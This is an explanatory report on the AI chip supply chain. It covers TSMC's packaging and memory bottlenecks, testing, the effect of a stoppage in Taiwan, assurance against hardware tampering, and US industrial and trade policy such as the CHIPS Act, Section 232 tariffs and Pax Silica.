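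A cheap newcomer finds few customers because designers would have to replace the logic and memory it ruined. If TSMC packages successfully 98 percent of the time, those figures put the cost of parts and packaging for the designers' good accelerators at about (7.0 + 31.5 + 8.3) ÷ 0.98, or $47.8 billion. If a rival charged nothing but succeeded 80 percent of the time, the designers would still pay (7.0 + 31.5) ÷ 0.80, or $48.1 billion, for logic and memory. Both results are rough, since Epoch AI's totals already include some losses. The 98 percent is TSMC's own figure, which 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* reported in October 2026 for packages 5.5 times as large as the area a lithography machine can expose at once.

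Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, and expects 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so outsiders cannot settle the difference.

Wafer counts also overstate growth in the number of accelerators, because packages are getting larger. By area alone, a 12-inch wafer has room for at most 14 packages of the current largest size, assuming the usual exposure area of 858 square millimetres. TSMC plans packages 14 times the exposure area in 2028, each with up to 20 memory stacks, and only five of those would fit on a wafer. Each larger package will do more computing, but the designer will also lose more if one is ruined.

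Chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported this in July for Nvidia's first American-made GB300 chips. Mint confirmed in December that TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia. TSMC plans at least two packaging plants in Arizona, and in June it signed a ten-year agreement with the American packaging company Amkor to expand capacity there (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Until those lines open, accelerators made from Arizona wafers depend on Taiwanese factories and on flights in and out of Taiwan.

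Intel's EMIB-T is the nearest alternative to CoWoS. When an analyst asked about it in July, Wei welcomed the competition because TSMC's own packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". Using Intel's packaging would let TSMC sell more wafers, which earn most of its revenue. Packaging brought in slightly over 10 percent of revenue in 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

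### Testing

Factories test an accelerator several times. In wafer probing, a machine lowers a card of fine needles onto each die while it is still on the wafer, and sends signals through the needles to find faulty dies. Memory makers also test their dies and finished stacks. After packaging, a second machine runs the whole unit in final test. In burn-in, the unit runs hot and at raised voltage so that weak parts fail in the factory instead of in a data centre.

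Probing saves the most money because a package contains many parts. If an accelerator has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and each part is 99 percent likely to be good, all ten are good in only 90 percent of packages (0.99 to the tenth power). With 4 logic dies and 20 stacks, the figure falls to 79 percent. If better probing makes each part 99.9 percent likely to be good, the figure for the larger package rises to about 98 percent.

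Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States make most of the large testers. A few specialists, such as FormFactor in the United States and Technoprobe in Italy, make the most demanding probe cards, and designers need a new card for every new chip. TSMC does some testing itself, and contract firms, including Amkor and Taiwan's ASE and King Yuan Electronics, do much of the rest. Moving the work takes time because engineers write a test program for one type of machine and spend months matching its results to failures in the field. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) projected that China and Taiwan would keep the largest shares of assembly, test and packaging capacity, with new plants in South-East Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe.

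Test capacity can limit output like any other step. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 testers that each run 600 hours a month and take 30 minutes per accelerator can test 1.2 million accelerators a month. If a more complicated chip takes 45 minutes, the same machines can test only 800,000, even if no factory or supplier is lost. Test times do tend to lengthen as chips grow.

Maps of the supply chain often omit testing. The OECD leaves assembly, test and packaging out of its database for now, because fabrication costs the most and has drawn the most attention from governments. Epoch AI tracks logic, memory and packaging. TSMC reports one budget line for "advanced packaging, testing, mask making and others", so outsiders cannot tell what it spends on testers. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a book of nearly 200 pages by a Taiwanese diplomat, covers packaging and testing together in about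 three pages. Analysts who treat testing as part of packaging will record no separate supplier for it, and so will not ask what would happen if Advantest stopped delivering. Testing is also a check against tampering, though it mainly finds accidental defects.

### The smallest of three numbers

An accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging together, so the number a designer can build is the smallest of the numbers each allows:

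output = min(logic, memory, packaging)

In Epoch AI's formulas, the number of accelerators that the logic supply allows is the number of wafers times the good dies per wafer, divided by the dies in one accelerator. The memory limit is the total gigabytes divided by the gigabytes in one accelerator, and the packaging limit is the number of CoWoS wafers times the packages per wafer. Analysts then reduce all three limits to account for packages that fail.

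Several of these inputs are trade secrets, but the limit each component sets on output can be estimated without them. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 97 percent of the world's HBM and 84 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and about 10 percent of leading-edge logic over the whole year. If their output that quarter is set at 100, all the HBM would have supported an output of 103 (100 ÷ 0.97), and all the CoWoS capacity 119 (100 ÷ 0.84). If they could outbid phone and computer makers for a fifth of the logic wafers those customers use, their share would rise from 10 to 28 percent, enough for an output of 280.

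| Change, each added to the ones above | Logic | Memory | Packaging | Output | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 280 | 103 | 119 | 103 | Memory |
| Memory supply grows by half | 280 | 155 | 119 | 119 | Packaging |
| Packaging grows from 70,000 to 100,000 wafers a month | 280 | 155 | 170 | 155 | Memory |
| Memory reaches double its 2025 level | 280 | 206 | 170 | 170 | Packaging |
| All accelerators move to 3 nm | 162 | 206 | 170 | 162 | Logic |

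The packaging increase uses the middle of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026, while the memory increases are assumptions. A 50 percent increase in memory raises output by only 16 percent because packaging then becomes the limit. Expanding packaging first would not have raised output.

The last row assumes that every accelerator needs as many wafers as before but can use only 3 nm ones, which made up about 41 percent of leading-edge wafers in late 2025. The designers' demand then equals 24 percent of the 3 nm supply, and winning a fifth of the rest brings their share to 40 percent, which makes logic the tightest limit instead of the loosest. TSMC is adding 3 nm capacity and converting 5 nm machines, so the figure of 162 is too low for late 2026. But the shift toward logic as a limit agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which identifies packaging as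 the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025 and memory later in 2025, and predicts that advanced logic will become a more serious limit over the next few years.

The 97 percent figure for memory is the least reliable input because it counts stacks that Nvidia bought and stored. If the true figure were 90 percent, memory would allow 111 and still be the limit.

People in the industry disagreed throughout 2026 about which step most limited supply. In January, TSMC's managers named their own wafer supply as the main obstacle to AI's growth. TechSoda argued that the limit had moved from packaging to memory in the first half of the year. Wei blamed packaging in July, and joked in December that there were no more wafers to share. The disagreement partly reflects who was speaking, but probably also real differences between companies, because a designer with a good memory contract and a poor place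 in TSMC's queue faces a different limit from a rival in the opposite position.

Published estimates of the packaging and memory shortages are inconsistent. TechSoda cites a packaging shortfall of about 10 percent by the end of 2026, while SK hynix puts memory demand at twice supply. If both estimates described the same accelerators, there would be enough memory for half of the accelerators customers want and enough packaging capacity for nine-tenths, so nearly half of TSMC's packaging lines would be idle. But TSMC's customers were still complaining about packaging in July, so at least one estimate must be wrong or refer to a different period.

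### Losing Taiwan's production

If Taiwan's factories stopped, AI data centres would keep running on the accelerators they have, but the supply of new chips would fall. Korean memory makers could continue production for a while, but their HBM would have almost no buyers, and the memory shortage would become a surplus within weeks. SK hynix would also have trouble making HBM4, because it relies on TSMC for the base die under each stack.

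TSMC's Arizona fabs could supply more of the logic for AI chips than their size suggests. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia used about three logic wafers for every four CoWoS wafers in 2025. At that rate, 30,000 Arizona wafers a month would be enough for 40,000 CoWoS wafers, two-fifths of the capacity Epoch AI expects TSMC to have at the end of 2026. Apple and other customers would have to give up their share of Arizona's output, and the dies would have to be packaged outside Taiwan. For AI, the lack of packaging outside Taiwan is therefore a more urgent weakness than the lack of logic fabrication.

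The earlier formula, (s − r) × T − K, gives a rough estimate of lost production. K can be estimated from Nvidia's inventory at the end of January 2026, which included $8.8 billion of finished goods at cost. Excluding older chips that Nvidia had been unable to sell to China and products other than AI accelerators, this equals about four to six weeks of production. The estimates below use four weeks. They also assume that Taiwan's share of supply, s, is 100 percent, and that the share firms elsewhere could cover, r, starts at 10 percent and rises evenly to 50 percent over five years, averaging 30 percent.

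| Stoppage | Weeks of output lost | Shortfall in total AI compute at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One month, nothing damaged | 0 | None |
| One month, all work in progress ruined | 14 | 14% after one year |
| One year | 43 | 41% after one year |
| Five years | 178 | 57% after five years |

The last column assumes that a year's normal output equals all the AI compute in use at the start, and that output would otherwise have stayed constant. Faster growth would change the percentages but not their order.

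A month-long stop in production that ruined no wafers would hardly affect supply, provided the stock was outside Taiwan when it happened. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so if the stop also ruined the wafers in production, customers would wait about 20 weeks rather than four. An earthquake or a long enough power cut could ruin the wafers.

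The five-year figure depends almost entirely on how fast other firms could build. Their advantages over a newcomer would be TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan and the working processes of Samsung and Intel. But many of TSMC's engineers, and the laboratories where it develops new processes, are in Taiwan. Rebuilding would also require lithography machines from ASML, which could not quickly increase its output. If production elsewhere covered only 30 percent of the lost output by the fifth year, and an average of 20 percent over the five years, the loss would be 204 weeks.

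Published estimates are mostly financial and cover far more than AI. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, estimated that electronics makers worldwide would lose about $490 billion in revenue if every Taiwanese foundry stopped for a year. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output, and a blockade about half as much. Its figures include sanctions, lost trade and falling financial markets as well as missing chips, so they cannot isolate the effect of losing TSMC. In January 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the prospect of a blockade or the destruction of Taiwan's chip capacity an "economic apocalypse", but he did not give a figure.

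The 2021 report also estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion, which is between five and six times TSMC's capital budget for 2026. The estimate predates the boom in AI accelerators and covers only foundries, so the packaging and test plants that accelerators also need would add to the cost and the time.

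## Tampering, theft and trust in the finished chip

Maps built to predict shortages are little help in detecting whether somebody has altered a chip or copied its design. A buyer worried about tampering or theft needs to know who handles the design or the chip, what they could change or copy, and whether anyone would notice.

These questions draw attention to different firms. ASML is a chokepoint, but it can build lithography machines without seeing a customer's layout. A small test contractor may hardly show up on a map of shortage risks if its customers could switch to a competitor, but its staff handle finished chips and know how those chips should behave.

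### Who has access at each stage

In 2022 a US congressional committee told the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to review how the Pentagon protects its chips. Her review, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), reported the consensus of 27 experts from government, defence contractors, the chip industry and universities. The last two columns below give their risk ratings for custom military chips. The other columns are a general outline.

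| Stage | Who has access | What could go wrong | Checks | Integrity risk | Confidentiality risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers, contractors, suppliers of software and core IP | Altered or copied files; unwanted functions in licensed circuitry | Restricted access, review of every change, comparison of successive versions | High | Depends on the project |
| Masks and wafers | Mask shop and foundry staff | Altered patterns, copied layouts, unauthorised extra wafers | Mask inspection, process records, wafer counts | Medium to low | Low |
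| Packaging | Packaging staff, suppliers of other parts | Substituted dies or components | X-ray images, identity codes in each die | High | Medium to high |
| Test | Test house staff | Resale of rejected chips, leaked test programs | Counting and destroying rejects | High | Medium to high |
| Distribution | Distributors, shippers, repairers | Relabelled used chips, swapped parts, altered firmware | Authorised sellers, serial numbers, signed firmware | No separate rating | No separate rating |

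The panel thought the consequences of tampering would be high at every stage, so integrity risk varies with how likely tampering is at each one. Mask-making and wafer fabrication scored lowest because advanced plants measure their work so closely that making an undetected change would be extremely difficult. TSMC's fabs therefore rank low for tampering risk, though they are the most worrying plants for AI chip shortages. The Pentagon had nevertheless concentrated its protection on mask-making and fabrication.

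The ratings are judgements by experts, some of them from the chip industry, rather than counts of incidents. They also suit some threats better than others. Process records could expose a rogue employee, but they might not expose a foundry that cooperated under government pressure, because the foundry would control the records.

Design scores high partly because later checks use the design files as their standard. If someone alters the files before the foundry receives them, mask inspectors will find that the masks match the altered files. Checking the files themselves requires access to all of them. Coleman describes a military GPS programme that required its vendors to hand over all design information, but licensing restrictions on other companies' circuitry left critical blocks missing, which limited the government's ability to rebuild and verify the design.

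### What inspection can detect

Testing shows that a chip does what its specification requires, but not that it does nothing else. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years. Engineers can prove mathematically that a circuit this simple is correct, but they need a specification to compare it with, and buyers of an accelerator rarely see the specifications for its internal blocks.

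Inspectors can also take a chip apart, photograph its layers and compare them with the layout. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contains an alteration and inspectors examine n of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A sample of 300 chips has a 95 percent chance of including an altered chip if one in a hundred is altered, and a 3 percent chance if one in ten thousand is. If every chip is altered, inspecting one is enough, provided the inspectors recognise the alteration. Destructive inspection therefore protects better against a change to a whole production run than against a change aimed at one customer. Coleman's panel found that the US national security community lacked the tools and staff to deal comprehensively with the most advanced chips.

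Chip makers can give each chip a secret key that lets its owner confirm who made it, a process called attestation. Attestation helps against counterfeits and swapped parts, but not against a fault or hidden function in the original design, because a genuine chip with that problem will also pass the check.

Accidental flaws give some idea of how long a design problem can escape notice. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a weakness that let programs read protected memory on most Intel processors made since 1995. By then, many skilled engineers had examined those processors for years.

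### Documented and disputed cases

Victims and intelligence agencies seldom publicise tampering, so any count of known cases would be too low. The best-documented cases involve governments. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970, and that the company sold weakened cipher machines to other governments. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe National Security Agency (NSA) staff intercepting network equipment during shipping and adding surveillance devices to it.

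Neither case involved a foundry adding circuits to a customer's chip. One compromise occurred during design and the other during distribution, which fits the panel's view that fabrication is the harder target. But an alteration during fabrication would also be the hardest to discover, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

Other allegations remain in dispute. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. Bloomberg stood by the story but did not produce an altered board. In 2012 two researchers in Britain reported a backdoor in a Microsemi chip with military uses. Microsemi denied designing any feature to bypass users' security,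 and other engineers thought the researchers had found a leftover test function. Even when inspectors find something unexpected, they cannot tell from the circuit who put it there or why.

Counterfeiting and theft are much easier to document than tampering, probably because the motive is usually money. In 2012 a US Senate inquiry reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC engineers over the theft of secrets about its 2-nanometre process. Inspecting finished chips will not prevent such thefts, so companies have to control what their own staff can see.

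### Two suppliers or one trusted supplier

Buyers usually reduce the risk of a shortage by adding a second supplier, but each supplier has an opportunity to tamper with the chip or steal its design. Suppose a company must choose who will make the logic die it designed for an AI accelerator. The figures in this example are invented. Any one foundry has a 5 percent chance of stopping production in a given year. A commercial foundry has a 1 percent chance of delivering altered dies and a 1 percent chance of leaking the design, while an accredited foundry with vetted staff has a 0.2 percent chance of each.

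| Arrangement | All supply stops | Some altered dies arrive | Average share of dies altered | Design leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One commercial foundry | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two commercial foundries | 0.25% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| One accredited foundry | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Two commercial foundries, with checks that catch half of all alterations | 0.25% | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |

The second foundry makes a complete stoppage much less likely but doubles the chance of a leak. It also doubles the chance that the company receives some altered dies, but if the two foundries share the work equally, each can alter only half the dies, so the average share of altered dies stays the same. One careless or disloyal foundry, however, can leak the whole design. Checks on the dies reduce the harm from tampering but not from leaks.

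The 0.25 percent figure assumes that the foundries fail independently. If one earthquake could stop both, the company would have to trust a second foundry while gaining little extra security of supply.

Standard parts involve less conflict. A voltage regulator that several firms sell contains none of the buyer's secrets, so a second supplier cannot leak any. A second supplier may even reduce the risk of counterfeits, because buyers are more likely to turn to unfamiliar brokers when their usual source runs out.

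The GPS programme eased the conflict in another way. Its designers kept military-specific features out of the chip until after manufacture, so the foundry never saw them. A company that did this could add foundries without exposing its most sensitive functions. But someone then has to load those functions into the finished chip, and Coleman's panel rated the integrity risk of that configuration step as high too.

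### From trusted foundries to evidence

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, long favoured accredited suppliers. It set up the Trusted Foundry Program with the NSA in 2003, according to Chesebrough (2023), and from 2012 it required accredited suppliers for custom military chips. Coleman's panel described the model as based on trusting people. Vetted staff keep classified designs secret, but the programme assumes, without verifying, that commercial practice protects integrity.

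The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concluded that this approach had cut the Pentagon off from advanced chips. If the department had built its own AI supercomputer from about 2018, its security rules would have limited it to chips made with a 90-nanometre process, which is many generations old. That limit eased when the foundry company GlobalFoundries won accreditation for its 12-nanometre process in March 2023, but Coleman found no plan to accredit anything finer.

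The alternative is to rely on data. Advanced fabs already record how they treat every batch of wafers, so an independent analyst could look for unexplained delays, unusual processing or more wafers than the customer ordered. Coleman's panel reviewed a pilot in which two design teams completed three chips at two foundries and delivered the requested data. Reviewers found previously undetected inconsistencies and vulnerabilities, which suggests the extra scrutiny was worthwhile. But companies' reluctance to share proprietary data was a major barrier, and the pilot had not yet finished evaluating fabrication. The panel also objected to the Pentagon's name for the method, "quantifiable assurance", because analysts can weigh evidence about a chip but cannot measure how safe it is. It recommended using both approaches, since data can reveal tampering but do not satisfy the legal rules on who may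 see classified designs.

The National Academies found that the change of approach was three years behind the requirements of a 2020 defence law. They recommended speeding it up and eventually letting programme managers buy advanced commercial chips without further review. This would spare future projects the years that the GPS programme spent justifying its choice of foundry, but it would also rely heavily on a method that Coleman's panel had described a year earlier as a prototype. The department has limited power to demand data because, as the National Academies also observed, leading chip firms do not seek its business and sometimes avoid it.

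Since then the department has pursued both approaches. In September 2024 it took charge of Secure Enclave, a $3 billion effort to create production capacity for advanced military chips (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). In July 2026 Intel finished a related programme in which defence companies made prototypes on its 18A process, one of the most advanced in the United States. *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips* (ExecutiveBiz) describes Secure Enclave as the next step for those customers, at production volumes. This could give the Pentagon a domestic source of chips far more advanced than 12-nanometre ones, but that source would depend heavily on a single company. A separate contract, worth up to $500 million, would engage several American foundries (Jamison, 2026, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential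 $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*).

The written rules have changed less. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) allows military branches to rely on accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance or other approved methods. It defines evidence-based assurance as "justified confidence" reached through a logical evaluation of evidence supported by data, but does not specify how much evidence is enough. The instruction also keeps in force the department's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), which requires custom chips to come from accredited suppliers unless none is available and the head of the branch or agency approves an exception, so evidence still serves mainly to justify exceptions.

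Guidance on what evidence to collect has also come slowly. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defined three levels of assurance for custom chips. In August 2026 the agency published detailed practices for custom chips called ASICs at the lowest level, along with a catalogue of threats in 18 categories, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The lowest level covers systems whose failure would reduce a government capability but leave essential operations intact. Reports on the other two levels, which cover more serious failures, are still to come.

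### Checking AI accelerators

Most of this policy does not cover the accelerators in AI data centres. The accreditation rule applies to custom chips, whereas Nvidia's standard GPUs are commercial products, even when a government buys them. Coleman's panel found that commercial products made up the vast majority of the Pentagon's chips, yet the department left them out of its work on quantifiable assurance.

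According to a summary by Rambus, which sells security circuitry, the NSA's 2026 guidance primarily covers packages with a single die, so only parts of it may apply to accelerators. Rambus argues that checking each component of a larger package cannot establish whether the combination is secure. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the panel's high rating for packaging risk supports it.

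Companies that use AI have even less information. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, found that 14 of 18 survey respondents (78 percent) had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chains, though the question covered software, data and models as well as hardware. The report lists firmware backdoors and unverified chip supplies among the hardware risks, and recommends procurement controls and testing before deployment. It also reports that buyers struggle to obtain assurance because metrics and standards are lacking. Its three detailed case studies concern poisoned training data, poisoned models and compromised software interfaces, so they provide little evidence about how often hardware is the weak point. The one chipmaking incident it mentions, malware at TSMC in 2018, disrupted production and is not known to have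 altered any chips.

Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, argues that governments and companies must verify the whole AI supply chain and not only individual components. This aim is sound because tampering at one stage can defeat the checks at the next, but applying equal scrutiny everywhere would repeat the Pentagon's mistake of spending heavily where the risk was low. Brackett also warns that policies will stall unless governments and industry agree on criteria for trusted AI infrastructure. Coleman's panel found in 2023 that no standard for chip assurance existed, though standards for cars and general computer security offered useful models. NIST, the US standards agency, has since held a workshop on how to measure chip security, including the use of reference data sets. Until such measures exist, buyers comparing accelerators will have to judge the risk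 of tampering from whatever each maker chooses to disclose.

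## How governments turn assessments into supply plans

An assessment gives a government a list of inputs that would be hard to replace, usually more than it can afford to address. For each input, the government can accept the risk, build a stockpile, find more suppliers, pay for production at home, share supply with allies, or have engineers redesign products to avoid the input. The earlier formula for lost production, (s − r) × T − K, helps compare these choices because they change different terms.

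| Choice | What it changes | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Nothing | Small losses, or losses that no affordable measure would reduce | The full loss if supply fails |
| Stockpile | K, the weeks of stock | Inputs that are cheap, keep well and do not go out of date | Runs out in a long stoppage |
| Diversify | s, the share of supply lost | Inputs with a second approved supplier that has spare capacity | Both suppliers may depend on one firm |
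| Build at home | s, for losses that begin abroad | Inputs with enough demand to keep a plant busy | Takes years, and the plant may need foreign inputs |
| Pool with allies | r, the share that others can cover | Embargoes aimed at one member | Little to share if all members lose supply together |
| Redesign | r, through substitutes or more sparing use | Products that change often anyway | Customers have to approve the new design |

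A stockpile can be ready within months, but a factory takes years, so a government may want to rely on a stockpile until a factory is ready. It has to buy the stock before a shortage, because buying during one makes it worse.

### Scoring memory and gallium

*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, sets out a method for deciding which chokepoints deserve action. It is designed for middle powers, which cannot make everything themselves. The method assesses each input on three axes. Exposure is how dependent the country is on the input and how hard it would be to switch. Strategic importance is how much losing access would matter. Feasibility is whether the government could act, alone or with allies.

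Each axis has four indicators, which analysts score from 1 to 5 against written descriptions. For example, an input that would take one to three years to replace scores 4 for replacement time. Analysts score exposure first and feasibility last, justify each score in a sentence or two, and choose the lower score when a case falls between two descriptions. A high score always means more risk, so a high feasibility score means the government can do little.

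Suppose a middle-sized European country has data centres, a few chip designers and an alumina refinery, but no memory factory. Rough scores for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and gallium might look like this:

| Axis | Indicator | HBM | Gallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Lack of substitutes | 4 | 5 |
| | Time to replace | 4 | 4 |
| | Supplier concentration | 4 | 5 |
| | Switching costs | 3 | 2 |
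| Strategic importance | Military use | 3 | 4 |
| | Suppliers' political alignment | 2 | 4 |
| | Breadth of disruption | 3 | 3 |
| | Importance to future innovation | 5 | 3 |
| Feasibility | Difficulty of building at home | 5 | 2 |
| | Difficulty of turning to allies | 3 | 3 |
| | Difficulty of shaping the market | 4 | 2 |
| | Lack of leverage in other supply chains | 4 | 4 |

The two inputs score almost the same on exposure (15 points against 16) and importance (13 against 14), but differ more on feasibility, where memory scores 16 and gallium 11. These totals are only a convenience, because the methods annex gives no formula for adding scores and Sim and colleagues warn against false precision.

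Sim and colleagues recommend "managed dependence" for a case like memory. The country should avoid tying itself to one supplier and protect its most sensitive uses, rather than try to build a memory industry. A stockpile of memory would help very little. For a country with 3 percent of world demand, a year's supply would cost about $0.9 billion at the prices the four largest American designers paid in 2025. The memory stacks would soon be a generation old, and the country has no plant that could package them with processors. It would do better to buy finished accelerators and use them.

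Gallium fits the "targeted intervention" posture, which is for inputs where a government has practical tools. If the country uses 5 tonnes a year, three years' supply would cost about $26 million at January 2026 prices, and gallium stores well. The government could also guarantee a price to help the refinery recover gallium. If a plant the size of the Greek one needed $580 a kilogram to stay open, and the market price fell back to its 2021 average of $277, the guarantee would cost about $15 million a year. Without a refinery, the score for building at home would rise to about 4, and the country would have to contribute to a plant elsewhere.

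The importance scores oddly include political alignment, which measures how likely a supplier's government is to cut off access rather than how much the loss would hurt. Without that indicator, memory scores 11 and gallium 10, so memory ranks above gallium instead of below it. Political alignment also doesn't prevent every disruption, since an earthquake in South Korea would stop memory deliveries even to its closest allies.

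The indicators also leave out stockpiles. Sim and colleagues deliberately exclude companies' contingency planning to keep the diagnosis separate from the response. But the helium shortage of 2026 showed how much stockpiles and recycling can change the outcome, and of two countries with identical scores, one could have two weeks of supply and the other two years. The indicators don't cover tampering or theft either.

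Three of the other postures apply when a government should act early because the market is still forming, or leave an input alone because it matters little or exposure is low. The last posture, "leverage as deterrence", applies to a country that controls a chokepoint itself. For the Netherlands, the leverage score for memory might fall from 4 to 1, since South Korean memory makers need ASML's machines. Sim and colleagues doubt that the Dutch could use this power freely, because ASML depends on a handful of customers and the Dutch government depends on Washington for its security.

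### What the CHIPS Act paid for

Congress acted on the 2021 review's call for public money with the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The act provided $39 billion for factories, about $11 billion for research and a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip plants, which Congress later raised to 35 percent.

The review had covered packaging as well as fabrication, but the Commerce Department spent mostly on fabrication. Its four largest awards, to Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung, came to about $25 billion, almost two-thirds of the factory money. Amkor received $407 million for a packaging plant in Arizona, and SK hynix received $458 million for one in Indiana that will package high-bandwidth memory, together about 2 percent of the factory money. Intel's award also covered some packaging, but the imbalance is still large. Taiwan's concentration of leading-edge fabrication shaped the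 spending, while its concentration of packaging had little influence until the AI boom drew attention to it.

The results fit that pattern, since TSMC still has to fly AI chips from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. The company took about four and a half years to get from announcing its first Arizona plant, in May 2020, to volume production at the end of 2024, which gives some idea of how long a well-funded, experienced company needs.

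The subsidies are only partly responsible for the new investment. TSMC made its announcement two years before the Act, and its $6.6 billion award is 2.5 percent of the $265 billion it has now promised to invest. The tax credit is worth far more to the company than the award, and since 2025 the threat of tariffs has given it another reason to build. Intel, the largest recipient, fell behind on its plans. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the company, paid for largely with grants it had not yet paid out, so taxpayers now share the risk that Intel fails to catch up.

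### The Section 232 tariff

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department began investigating semiconductors in April 2025 and sent its report to President Trump that December. *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach*, a January 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq, reports that the department has not published it. Outsiders therefore know the findings only from the president's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

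The Commerce Department found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. It also found that the country makes too few lithography and etching tools. It described chips as essential to radar, missile guidance and all 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure. A chip made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan presumably does not count as fully manufactured in the United States, which would help explain why the 10 percent figure is so low after three years of subsidies.

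Commerce recommended starting with a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips while officials negotiated with other governments. Broader and "significant" tariffs would follow, with relief for companies that invest in American production. The first tariff took effect on 15 January 2026.

The Section 232 semiconductor tariff covers very few chips. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* gives the technical limits as two narrow bands of computing performance and memory speed. Nvidia's H200, an accelerator introduced in 2023, falls inside the first band, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful for either. Buyers are also exempt if they use the chips in large American data centres, research, start-ups, public services, consumer products or civil industry. However, the proclamation rules out the usual refund of duty on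 goods that a company imports and then re-exports. The tariff therefore falls heavily on chips that pass through the United States on their way elsewhere, such as the H200s that Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China.

The findings about defence had almost no effect on this design. Radars and missiles need specialised chips, many of them old, while the tariff applies only to AI accelerators. Commerce relied mainly on the share of chips made on American soil, a measure that fits the second phase, which would reward companies for building there. But a tariff treats a Dutch machine or a South Korean memory chip like any other import. It does not account for how long a replacement would take to develop, and a duty on lithography tools would make American factories more expensive to build.

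Negotiations have mattered more than the tariff so far. In January, Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of American investment in return for better treatment. A company building an American plant may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties, and 1.5 times its capacity once the plant is finished. With a plant of 30,000 wafers a month, it could import 75,000 a month duty-free during construction. Afterwards it could import 45,000 and make 30,000 at the plant, which is the same total. The arrangement therefore gives companies a strong reason to start a plant but less reason to finish it quickly.

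The broader tariff had still not appeared by late November. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised in September that it would be "targeted" and would spare companies that produce in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The tariffs that the administration proposed in November under a different law exempt chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that some parts for testing equipment are not exempt, which could affect Teradyne, Advantest and FormFactor. Chokepoint maps also tend to overlook testing.

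### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to secure supply through the Pax Silica partnership, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Seven countries signed at the start, and 25 parties had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The European Union joined in June. In the non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories agree in general terms to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to cooperate on semiconductors, minerals, energy, logistics and other parts of the AI supply chain.

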